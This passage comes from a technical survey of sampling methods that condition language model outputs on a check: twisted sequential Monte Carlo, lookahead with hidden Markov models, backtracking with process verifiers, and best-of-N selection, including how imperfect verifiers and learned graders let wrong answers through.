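The estimating function is called the twist. Write ψ(s) for its value at the prefix s, and set it to 1 for the empty prefix. The program starts with N empty texts and repeats three operations:

1. Extend each text with a token v drawn from the base model.
2. Give each text the weight ψ(sv)/ψ(s), which is above 1 if the new token improved its prospects.
3. Draw N texts from the current N, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. This is the resampling step.

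When the texts are complete, their actual scores replace ψ(sv) in the weights, so a rejected text gets weight zero. The program draws its output according to these final weights.

In the running example, A and B have base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and survival probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6. Suppose seven of ten texts begin with A and three with B, and the twist exactly equals the survival probability. The total weight is 7 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.5. Each draw therefore has probability (7 × 0.1)/2.5 = 0.28 of picking a text that begins with A, the same as A's probability under exact conditioning.

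The base model doesn't always produce a seven-to-three split, though. Across all possible splits of ten texts, the expected share of A after resampling is 0.33. With 100 texts it is 0.284, and with a single text it is still 0.7, because resampling can only draw that same text. Even with a perfect twist, the error shrinks only as the number of texts grows.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this error when the twist is perfect. It draws each token with probability proportional to p(v | s) · ψ(sv) instead of p(v | s), so even a single text follows the right distribution. This requires a twist value for every token in the vocabulary, and they design the twist network to make that practical.

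The weights also estimate the acceptance rate, h(start). In the example, the average weight is 2.5/10 = 0.25, which equals h(start). In general, the product of the average weights over all the steps is an unbiased estimate of h(start), however poor the twist. Someone running the program can therefore estimate the acceptance rate, which can't be recovered from the accepted texts alone.

Zhao and colleagues use this estimate to test samplers. Its logarithm is, on average, below the true logarithm. If they have one exact sample from the desired distribution, they can build a second run around it that gives a log estimate above the true logarithm on average. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on how far the sampler's output diverges from exact conditioning.

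### The best twist

The optimal twist, up to a constant factor, is the expected score of the finished text:

ψ*(s) = Σ p(continuation | s) · score(s + continuation), summed over all continuations

If accepted texts score 1 and rejected texts score 0, the optimal twist is the survival probability h(s). Like h, the optimal twist has a value at each prefix equal to the average of its values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities.

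An imperfect twist makes the program less efficient but doesn't change the distribution it approaches as N grows, unless the twist is zero for a prefix that could still succeed, because the program then drops that prefix permanently. When the weights along a text are multiplied together, the twist values cancel, as the survival probabilities did under exact conditioning, and only the score remains. If the twist was too low early on, later weights make up for it, provided that some of the undervalued texts survive, whereas masking has no such correction.

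The most direct way to learn a twist is to generate many texts in advance, check them, and train a network to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will pass, as Yang and Klein's FUDGE (2021) does. Other methods penalise violations of the averaging rule. Zhao and colleagues propose contrastive twist learning, which raises the twist on prefixes of accepted texts and lowers it on prefixes the current twist favours. They chose a training objective that heavily penalises giving too little probability to prefixes of accepted texts, because a poor twist could otherwise discard good texts early.

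Twisted sequential Monte Carlo has been used to produce undesirable outputs for safety testing, write reviews with a chosen sentiment, and fill in missing passages. With learned twists, it could closely approximate the target distribution even when drawing tokens from the base model, though this could require generating many texts in parallel.

### Solving mathematics problems

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to school and competition mathematics. The program extends each solution one reasoning step at a time. It resamples at most five times, never in the first 50 tokens, and works in batches of 40 solutions. After generating 240 solutions to a problem, it chooses the final answer by a vote, either plain or weighted by a verifier's scores.

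The baselines choose an answer by a vote among 240 independently generated solutions. Some weight the votes with an outcome verifier, which scores finished solutions, and others with a process verifier, which scores unfinished ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the GSM8K benchmark and the harder MATH500, with two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Llemma, GSM8K | Llemma, MATH500 | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH500 |
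|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, most probable tokens | 38.2 | 19.4 | 61.2 | 30.8 |
| Plain vote | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Weighted vote, outcome verifier | 78.7 | 43.0 | 86.6 | 55.0 |
| Weighted vote, process verifier with human labels | 73.6 | 43.2 | 87.0 | 55.2 |
| Weighted vote, process verifier with automatic labels | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 52.6 |
| Twisted sampling, plain vote | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
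| Twisted sampling, weighted vote | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

The two plain votes differ only in how the program generated the solutions, so comparing them isolates the effect of resampling. Resampling added about 3 percentage points in three of the four columns and 5.6 in the other.

The program can't look up the correct answer to a new problem, so it uses a learned estimate for the final score too. Its solutions therefore approach the base model's distribution reweighted by estimated rather than actual correctness.

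Feng and colleagues used the square root of the estimated survival probability as the twist. They prove that this choice minimises the variance of the next weights when the base model draws the next step. In the running example, the square roots are 0.32 and 0.77, so after resampling about 49 per cent of the texts begin with A, instead of 28 per cent. The final weights bring the share back to 28 per cent. Keeping more A texts until then helps because so few of them pass that a small group would often contain no successes. With Llemma on MATH500, the square root gave better results than the plain estimate.

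Two other twists did worse. One used human-labelled step correctness, which is ideally 1 while a correct solution is still reachable and 0 otherwise. This is the same crude estimate as hard masking, and it didn't improve performance. The other used survival estimates for a different model's continuations. It did better than step correctness but worse than estimates for the model writing the solution. A weaker model may be unable to reach a correct solution from a step that a stronger model could build on.

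### Looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

A trained twist usually works for only one check. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* describes Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), which learns to approximate the base model's continuations and then calculates the chance that a continuation will meet whichever constraint the user sets.

It does this with a hidden Markov model, which generates text by moving among a fixed number of hidden states and emitting a token from each. Given the current hidden state, later tokens don't depend on the earlier text. A program can therefore work backwards from the end of the text and compute, for each state, the probability that the remaining tokens will satisfy a constraint. If a sentence must contain certain words, the program calculates this probability separately for each stage of progress towards including them. It stores the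 results in a table before it starts writing.

During writing, the program only has to estimate which hidden state the prefix corresponds to. The estimated survival probability is

ĥ(s) = Σ q(z | s) · q(E | z, progress so far), summed over all hidden states z

where q denotes the hidden Markov model's probabilities. In LTLA, a small added layer computes q(z | s) from the base model's internal representation of the prefix. One further calculation updates the result for every candidate token, and the decoder then weights each token by p(v | s) · ĥ(sv).

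An ordinary hidden Markov model has to infer the state by itself, which is why it barely distinguished "coach" from "employee" in the earlier example. LTLA infers the state more accurately, but the number of states still limits how much information about the prefix can influence the predicted continuation. With 1,024 states, the limit is 10 bits.

In one test, a fine-tuned GPT-2 model had to write sentences containing given words. LTLA and an ordinary hidden Markov model both met the requirement 100 per cent of the time, and FUDGE met it 47.0 per cent of the time. LTLA's sentences were closer to human-written references than the ordinary model's, with BLEU-4 scores of 0.321 and 0.290 respectively. The decoder in this test searched for high-scoring sentences instead of sampling, so these figures don't show how close the method comes to exact conditioning.

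In a second test, LTLA steered GPT-2 away from toxic continuations, reducing average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015. The ordinary hidden Markov model reduced it to 0.016, so the more accurate inference made little difference. LTLA increased generation time by 14 per cent, while two earlier guidance methods, GeDi and DExperts, took two to three times as long as the base model.

### How errors accumulate

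LTLA applies its estimates directly to each token and has no resampling stage to correct them later. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors can grow with this kind of decoding.

Suppose a base model writes a, b and c with equal probability, and the check rejects any text containing c. Exact conditioning makes a and b equally likely at every position. Suppose also that the survival estimate is perfect except that it is 10 per cent too high whenever the latest token is a. The decoder chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524. Over 1,000 tokens, it writes 524 a's on average instead of 500, which is 1.5 standard deviations too many. The total variation distance from exact conditioning is about 0.55. In general, this distance grows with the square root of the length until it approaches its maximum.

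These errors accumulate because the estimates at successive steps do not fully cancel. At each step, the decoder divides by the average estimate over the possible next tokens. This average cancels the previous step's numerator only if each prefix's estimate equals the average of the estimates one token later. Rohatgi and colleagues call estimates with this property consistent and prove that the errors from such estimates do not grow with the length of the text. Training a network to predict outcomes does not ensure that its estimates are consistent.

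Estimates can also arrive late. If the estimate for a prefix doesn't yet reflect its last token, it is the same for every candidate, so the decoder follows the base model. The estimate one token later shows whether the choice was good, but a decoder that only moves forward can't go back and change it.

### Early deletion and lost diversity

Later resampling can correct a wrong estimate, but only if some of the affected texts remain. Suppose the twist in the running example puts B's survival probability at 0.06 instead of 0.6. Starting from seven A texts and three B texts, each draw picks a B text with probability 0.18/0.88 = 0.20. Any B texts that remain will get larger weights later, which compensate for the error. But in about one run in ten, resampling drops all the B texts, and later weights can't restore them. Using more parallel texts makes this less likely.

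Resampling reduces diversity even when all the weights are equal. Drawing ten times with replacement from ten texts leaves only 6.5 different ones on average. The copies can continue differently, but they share everything written so far. After a few dozen resampling steps, all ten usually descend from one text and have the same opening. Ten texts from one run are therefore not independent samples, and if they share a first paragraph, copying may be the only reason.

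Programs can limit this loss by resampling only when the weights are unequal enough. A common measure of how unequal they are is the effective sample size. To compute it, a program rescales the weights to add up to 1 and divides 1 by the sum of their squares. The effective sample size is 10 for ten equal weights and 5.4 for the seven A and three B texts with correct weights.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) restores diversity by rewriting the last few blocks of tokens in duplicated texts with low scores. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule to decide whether to keep each change. It estimates future scores with trial continuations, so it doesn't need to train a twist. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval and 78.4 per cent of MATH500, outperforming a reinforcement learning method called GRPO.

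These results don't show that the method samples accurately from a particular distribution. The resampling stage targets a distribution that sharpens each next-token choice, while the rewriting stage targets one based on the power distribution. The combination isn't guaranteed to converge to either.

### Process verifiers and backtracking

A process verifier, which checks unfinished text, can greatly reduce the number of calls to the model. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that writes D random bits when only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Rejection sampling needs D × 2ᴰ calls on average. If a perfect process verifier checks each bit and the program redraws only the bits that fail, the average is 2D. For D = 20, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

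Their ideal process verifier indicates only whether some acceptable text begins with the prefix. They note that redrawing until the verifier accepts the prefix is equivalent to hard masking and has the same distortion. They aim to produce one acceptable text, and the distortion may not matter for that.

Even for that goal, the verifier may need to account for the model's probabilities. In another of their constructions, a model writes D − 1 random bits and then a last bit that makes the number of 1s odd. After one secret string of D − 1 bits, it makes the number even instead, and the check accepts only strings with an even number of 1s. Without further information, finding an accepted text takes on the order of 2ᴰ⁻¹ calls. A verifier that knows only the check would approve every prefix of D − 1 bits, since some last bit always makes the number of 1s even. The survival probability is zero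 for any prefix that the model cannot complete into an accepted text, so it would reveal the secret string bit by bit.

Some methods accept any step that scores above a threshold. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), a model scores each of its own reasoning steps and redraws those below the threshold, within a fixed budget. If every attempt at a step fails, the model keeps the highest-scoring one. Even with unlimited attempts, such a rule would have the same weakness as hard masking, because it treats all passing steps alike.

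A learned verifier often detects a problem only several tokens after it occurs. Botta and colleagues therefore let the program erase the last few tokens when the verifier rejects the text. In one test, a small model had to complete bracket strings from prefixes where it had previously made mistakes. Allowing up to four backtracks of six tokens each raised the success rate from 33.1 per cent with ordinary sampling to 92.1 per cent.

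The 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama also wrote test cases for a Python function. With backtracking, 71.4 per cent of the requested cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0 per cent for the best ordinary sampling. The difference is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty. After each backtrack, the program replaces the erased tokens with the most probable ones instead of sampling, which also moves the output away from exact conditioning.

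Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, backtracks in a way that preserves the right distribution. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree and walks around it at random. From a prefix s, it chooses among moves with these weights:

- Adding a token v has weight p(v | s) · ĥ(sv).
- Erasing the last token has weight ĥ(s).

The walk also stays where it is half the time, which ensures that it settles into a stable pattern. The link between s and sv has weight p(sv) · ĥ(sv), where p(sv) is the base probability of the whole prefix. When the walk moves, it follows each link from the current prefix with probability proportional to the link's weight, so in the long run it visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished text x has only one link, with weight p(x) · score(x), so the walk visits finished texts exactly in proportion to p(x) · score(x), as intended. The estimates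 for unfinished text affect only how quickly the walk reaches these proportions.

The speed guarantee assumes that the program has the true score of every finished text and that every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. For texts of L tokens, the walk then takes roughly L² steps to approach its long-run distribution. It may stop at an unfinished prefix, and repeating the process until it stops at a finished text brings the total to about L³ steps. Masking's estimate of 1 for every completable prefix can be wrong by an enormous factor, so the guarantee would be of little use for masking.

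Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that doesn't require true final scores and allows large errors on rare prefixes. If the estimates are accurate on average over accepted texts, VGB gives most accepted texts a probability not too far below the correct one. Accuracy averaged over the base model's own texts is not enough, because accepted texts may be so rare among them that errors on accepted texts barely affect the average.

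The experiments stopped the walk at the first finished text to save time, which can introduce some bias. In the three-letter task with trained estimates, VGB was still closer to exact conditioning than token-by-token reweighting, and its advantage grew with length. When a small Qwen model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better (an error of 69.8 versus 92.2), but the types of data it used did not clearly differ. The improvements generally required more computation.

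### How many parallel texts are enough

Backtracking has to make its moves one at a time, whereas sequential Monte Carlo can extend all its texts at once. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for the parallel method that depends on two quantities.

One is C, the largest factor by which exact conditioning raises the probability of any token. In the running example, choosing B first gives a factor of 2.4, but a token that turns an A text into a certain success gives a factor of 10. The other quantity is D, a limit on the chi-squared divergence between the correct distribution of prefixes and the one implied by the estimates. This divergence is zero for perfect estimates and becomes very large if the estimates nearly exclude prefixes that often lead to acceptance. With N parallel texts and L steps, the total variation distance from exact conditioning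 is at most

L · √(C · (D + 1) / N)

This bound is very cautious. With 100 steps, C = 2 and perfect estimates, it requires two million parallel texts to guarantee a distance of 0.1. Golowich and colleagues also prove that standard sequential Monte Carlo can need on the order of √L texts, even with perfect estimates. The true requirement lies between these limits.

Even with perfect estimates, competition between texts causes error, as in the earlier calculation where ten texts gave A an average share of 0.33. Golowich and colleagues avoid this error by testing each extension separately. Their modified program picks a partial text at random, adds a token, and keeps the result with probability ĥ(sv) / (η · ĥ(s)), repeating this until it has N texts. The constant η must be at least the largest factor by which one token can raise the estimate, so that this probability never exceeds 1. With perfect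 estimates, a single text is then enough for exact conditioning.

With imperfect estimates, no fixed number of partial texts is enough at every length if a method chooses them without using later scores. The proof allows estimates to be wrong by a factor of up to about 20 and shows that the required number grows at least as fast as log L / (4 log log L), where L is the number of steps. This bound is only about 1 at 10,000 steps, so it implies little about practical lengths.

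Testing these guarantees requires a task with a known survival function. Golowich and colleagues created one by running a small Qwen model under one prompt while steering it towards its own distribution under another. The ratio of the text's probabilities under the two prompts gives the exact twist. As the theory predicts, sampling errors were larger when the estimates were less accurate and when next-token probabilities differed more between the two prompts.

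With 32 parallel texts, sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well as choosing the best of 32 independent solutions on the vast majority of MATH500 mathematics problems. But on ten problems where the researchers varied how sharply the process verifier separated good prefixes from bad ones, accuracy was often higher when the output diverged further from the correct distribution. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also lose some kinds of correct ones. Losing those correct solutions increases the sampling error but doesn't matter to someone who needs only one correct answer.

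Feng and colleagues improved their results by doing the opposite, using a square root to make the scores less sharp. They measured the outcome of a vote over 240 solutions, whereas Golowich and colleagues measured the accuracy of one solution picked at random after resampling. A vote can benefit from keeping unlikely solutions long enough to see whether they succeed, while a single random pick is more likely to be correct if the program has already removed the unlikely ones.

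## Best-of-N sampling with an external verifier

Best-of-N sampling chooses among finished answers, unlike twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which intervenes during generation. A program draws N answers from the base model, runs an outcome verifier on each, and returns one that passed or, if the verifier gives scores, the one with the highest score. The verifier may be a set of unit tests, a proof checker or a learned grader.

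Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues applied the method to mathematical reasoning in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 school-level problems, the GSM8K dataset, and had a fine-tuned GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each new problem, they generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

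The method is now routine. *FUSE* (2026) describes it as a key part of many techniques that use more computation to produce an answer, usually with another language model or a reward model (a network trained to score answers) as the verifier. Developers also use it to select training data.

### Passing or failing

Let Z be the share of the base model's answers that pass, which is h(start) in the earlier notation. Suppose the program picks at random among the passing answers, or among all N if none passes. All N fail with probability (1 − Z)ᴺ. Otherwise the program returns a random accepted text, which follows exact conditioning because the drafts are independent and the choice depends only on which of them passed. The probability of returning a text x is therefore

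[1 − (1 − Z)ᴺ] · p(x)/Z if x is accepted

(1 − Z)ᴺ · p(x)/(1 − Z) if x is rejected

In the running example, Z is 0.25, so the probability that all four drafts fail is 0.316. Texts that begin with A make up 28 per cent of accepted texts and 84 per cent of rejected ones. The probability that the output begins with A is therefore 0.684 × 0.28 + 0.316 × 0.84 = 0.457, which is between the base model's 0.70 and the 0.28 given by exact conditioning. With 16 drafts, this probability falls to 0.286.

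The total variation distance from exact conditioning is the probability of returning a rejected text, (1 − Z)ᴺ. In the example, sixteen drafts reduce it to 0.01. If only one answer in a thousand passes, reaching 0.01 takes about 4,600 drafts.

A program can also return nothing when every draft fails. Each answer it returns then follows exactly the model's distribution for that question, conditioned on passing the verifier, whatever N is. But the program answers questions with higher pass rates more often. With four drafts, it returns an answer 94 per cent of the time if the question's pass rate is 50 per cent, and 4 per cent of the time if the pass rate is 1 per cent. Someone who sees only the answers will think the questions were easier than they were.

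### Returning the highest score

With a scoring verifier, the effect on a text depends on its rank. Let u be the share of the base model's texts that score below it. The text wins if it is one of the N drafts and the other N − 1 all score lower. If every text is individually rare and no two have the same score, selection multiplies the text's probability by

N · uᴺ⁻¹

With four drafts, a text near the top of the ranking becomes four times as probable, a median text half as probable, and a text at the 25th percentile one-sixteenth as probable. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive an exact formula that also covers common texts in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The probability of returning x is F(x)ᴺ − F⁻(x)ᴺ, where F(x) is the chance that one draft scores no higher than x and F⁻(x) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N therefore never multiplies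 a text's probability by more than N.

The rare-text formula also gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. Over the winners, the logarithm of the multiplying factor averages log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. The winner's rank has density N · uᴺ⁻¹, so log u averages −1/N, and the divergence is

log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence with N drafts is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Researchers had often used this expression as the exact divergence. It equals 0.64 nats for four drafts and 3.62 nats for 100.

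The bound is close to the true divergence when scores are distinct and the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in N drafts. It is loose when the best answer is already common. In Beirami and colleagues' example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the grader prefers one. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as N increases. Ties also make the bound loose, even if every text is rare. With a pass/fail verifier, the divergence can't exceed log(1/Z), which is 1.39 nats in the A/B example. With four drafts, the divergence is 0.41 nats and the bound is 0.64. With 100 drafts, the divergence is 1.39 nats and the bound is 3.62.

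As the number of drafts grows, the output distribution under a pass/fail verifier converges to the model's distribution conditioned on passing, while under a scoring verifier with no ties it keeps shifting towards the highest scores. Even then, best-of-N selection favours high scores less strongly than accepting only the top 1/N of texts would, since 37 per cent of the winners among 100 drafts come from outside the top 1 per cent.

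Ranking also favours openings whose results vary widely. Suppose a model begins half its texts with C and half with D. All the C texts rank in the middle half, and the D texts are split evenly between the top and bottom quarters, so both groups have the same average rank. But with four drafts, the winner begins with D 69 per cent of the time, because a D text wins whenever any draft lands in the top quarter. The next-token formula for scored texts also applies here, with N · uᴺ⁻¹ as the score. Under it, a token gains probability if enough of its continuations rank near the top, even if many others are poor.

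### Accepted and correct

So far, acceptance has meant passing the check. But people who use best-of-N usually want a correct answer, and a verifier can pass wrong answers and fail correct ones.

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers to a question are correct, and the verifier passes 90 per cent of the correct answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes 90 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the answers it passes are correct. Drawing more answers doesn't change this fraction, because the numbers of correct and wrong answers that pass grow in the same proportion.

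Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for a program that picks at random among passing answers and returns nothing if none passes. Let a be the probability that a draft is correct and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all. The probability of returning a correct answer is

(a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

It rises with N towards a ceiling of a/s. In the example, a is 0.09 and s is 0.135.

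| Drafts | At least one draft is correct | At least one draft passes | Program returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 77% | 51% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 67% |

The ceiling also depends on how often the model answers the question correctly. To get the odds that an accepted answer is correct, multiply the odds before checking, here 1 to 9, by the ratio of the pass rate for correct answers to that for incorrect ones, here 18, which gives 2 to 1. If only 1 per cent of the model's answers were correct, 15 per cent of the answers the same verifier accepted would be correct.

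Although the share of accepted answers that are correct is fixed for each question, it can fall across a set of questions as N grows. Suppose the model answers half the questions correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other half 1 per cent of the time. With one draft per question, 94 per cent of accepted answers are correct, because nearly all of them are answers to easy questions. With 100 drafts, almost every hard question also has an accepted answer, usually a wrong one, and the share falls to 57 per cent.

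Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They used the original unit tests of the HumanEval programming benchmark as the verifier, then judged correctness with the much larger test suite of HumanEval+. One task was to write a function that keeps only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Several weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

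Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each false pass. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. Programs that passed falsely were also less readable than correct ones. For example, they followed naming conventions less closely.

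Iyengar's measurements can be consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' comparison, though they seem to conflict. On HumanEval, only 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. These figures are the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues compare the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong programs a model writes. A strong model writes fewer. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and 31 per cent of its errors pass, about 3 per cent of its accepted programs are wrong (assuming all the correct ones pass). For a model that is right 10 per cent of the time, with 1.5 per cent of its errors passing, the figure is 12 per cent.

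The number of attempts is useful evidence about whether an accepted answer is correct, but a reader who sees only that answer doesn't know the number. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts the model needed before an answer passed, and had human experts re-examine the passing answers. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

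### Judges that share mistakes

Language-model judges can pass wrong answers much more often than unit tests do. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers to MATH-500 problems. A judge picked at random passed 93 per cent of the correct answers and 51 per cent of the wrong ones. A pass therefore less than doubled the odds that an answer was correct.

Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine raised the pass rate to 53 per cent for wrong answers and 96 per cent for correct ones, so accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts cut the pass rate for wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 drafts per question, this raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points.

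False rejections matter most when there are few drafts. Iyengar also examined an agent that fixes bugs in real software, using problems from SWE-Bench Verified. With one attempt per problem and no verifier, it solved 32.5 per cent. Discarding attempts that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1 per cent, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold was worthwhile.

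### Over-optimising a learned grader

False passes limit a pass/fail verifier's accuracy, but sampling more drafts doesn't make its accepted answers to a given question worse. More drafts can lead to worse answers when the verifier selects by a learned score. Results from Cobbe and colleagues' smaller verifier, with 6 billion parameters, improved up to 400 drafts and then began to decline. They suggested that larger searches were finding wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

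The example of C and D shows how this can happen. Wrong answers can have lower scores on average and still win a large search if their scores vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for scores that follow bell curves. The highest of n scores from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). The mean matters most when n is small and the standard deviation when n is large. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

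n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

drafts, where c stands for correct and w for wrong. This is only a rough guide to where accuracy turns down, and it is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 drafts. At 1.3 it comes at about 260, and at 1.2 at about 270,000, which few users would ever reach.

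Beyond the crossover, accuracy tends towards zero instead of levelling off. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for other score distributions in which very high scores are more common among wrong answers than among correct ones. In these cases, the grader's accuracy on typical answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answer selected by a large search.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a guarantee that doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores. Let ε² be the grader's average squared error on the base model's answers. Best-of-N raises an answer's probability by at most a factor of N, so the average squared error on its winners is at most Nε². The typical error can therefore grow to √N · ε. A grader whose typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could have a typical error of 0.5 on the winners when N is 100.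 Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate. A larger N also makes it more likely that one of the drafts is good, so in such cases an intermediate N is best.

The experiment used the small model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models and 8,192 drafts per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with the base model. "Pessimistic" is an alternative method from the same paper.

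| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Best-of-N did worse on GSM8K than a single answer when it used the smallest grader, but it gave large gains with the two largest, even at 8,192 drafts. Over-optimisation therefore depends on the combination of grader, task and model, and a large N does not always cause it.

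The pessimistic method multiplies an answer's probability by max(0, (score − λ)/β). The user chooses β, and the program sets λ so that these factors average 1. Because the largest possible factor depends on β instead of N, drawing more answers only brings the output closer to a fixed distribution. Many of the differences in the table are within statistical error. The pessimistic method's figures also use the best β for each case, which a user would have to find by testing.

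Another remedy, in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), lowers the scores of unusual answers. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treats a poor prediction as a sign that the score is unreliable. On GSM8K, accuracy with this method kept improving as N increased, while accuracy with ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell.

### Proof checkers and the statements they check

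The obvious response is to use a better verifier. If the false-pass rate in the earlier example fell from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent, 99.5 per cent of accepted answers would be correct, instead of two-thirds. More thorough unit tests lower the false-pass rate, and a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by formal rules, can bring it close to zero. Stroebl and colleagues class such checkers as verifiers without false passes.

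The verifier must be more reliable on harder problems, because what matters is its false-pass rate relative to the model's success rate. If a model finds a real proof once in a million attempts and exploits a fault in the checker equally often, half of the accepted proofs are false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that Lean recently had a bug of this kind, but still treats Lean code as important evidence, provided that someone has made certain checks on code written by AI.

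Faults in the checker are probably a smaller concern than a mismatch between what Lean checks and what the reader thinks it checks. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement attached to it, which may not be the statement the reader has in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, many of them with Lean code. It withdrew three over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a further finding from the Xena post that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main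 result whenever a paper came with Lean code would be wrong about one time in eight.

A formal statement can also look right but be wrong. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) lists several ways this happens: the statement may include its own conclusion among the assumptions, hide unproved steps inside a definition, or claim that an object exists when a trivial object satisfies the claim. Lean accepts proofs of all of these. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of formalised results from economics and computer science, the most common problem was errors in translating statements.

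Formal specifications for software have the same weakness. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with human-written formal specifications in Lean. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Many specifications were too loose, for instance because they left some of a function's behaviour open. Lean can then certify a program that doesn't match the task description.

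A correct formal theorem also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying prose is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the formal theorem. But a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument, or reuse one of its steps, has to check that argument separately.

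Selection makes mistranslation more likely if the model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes one such system, AxiomProver, which translates a problem into Lean and then searches for a proof, while a separate checker verifies each step. Suppose a model like this translates a hard problem faithfully in nine attempts out of ten. It finds a proof for one in a hundred of the faithful translations and for half of the unfaithful ones, which happen to be easy. Faithful translations then make up 90 per cent of the attempts but only 0.009/(0.009 + 0.05), or 15 per cent, of the accepted proofs. The formal statement is an early choice, like A or B, and selection reweights it in the same way, by its chance of leading to acceptance.

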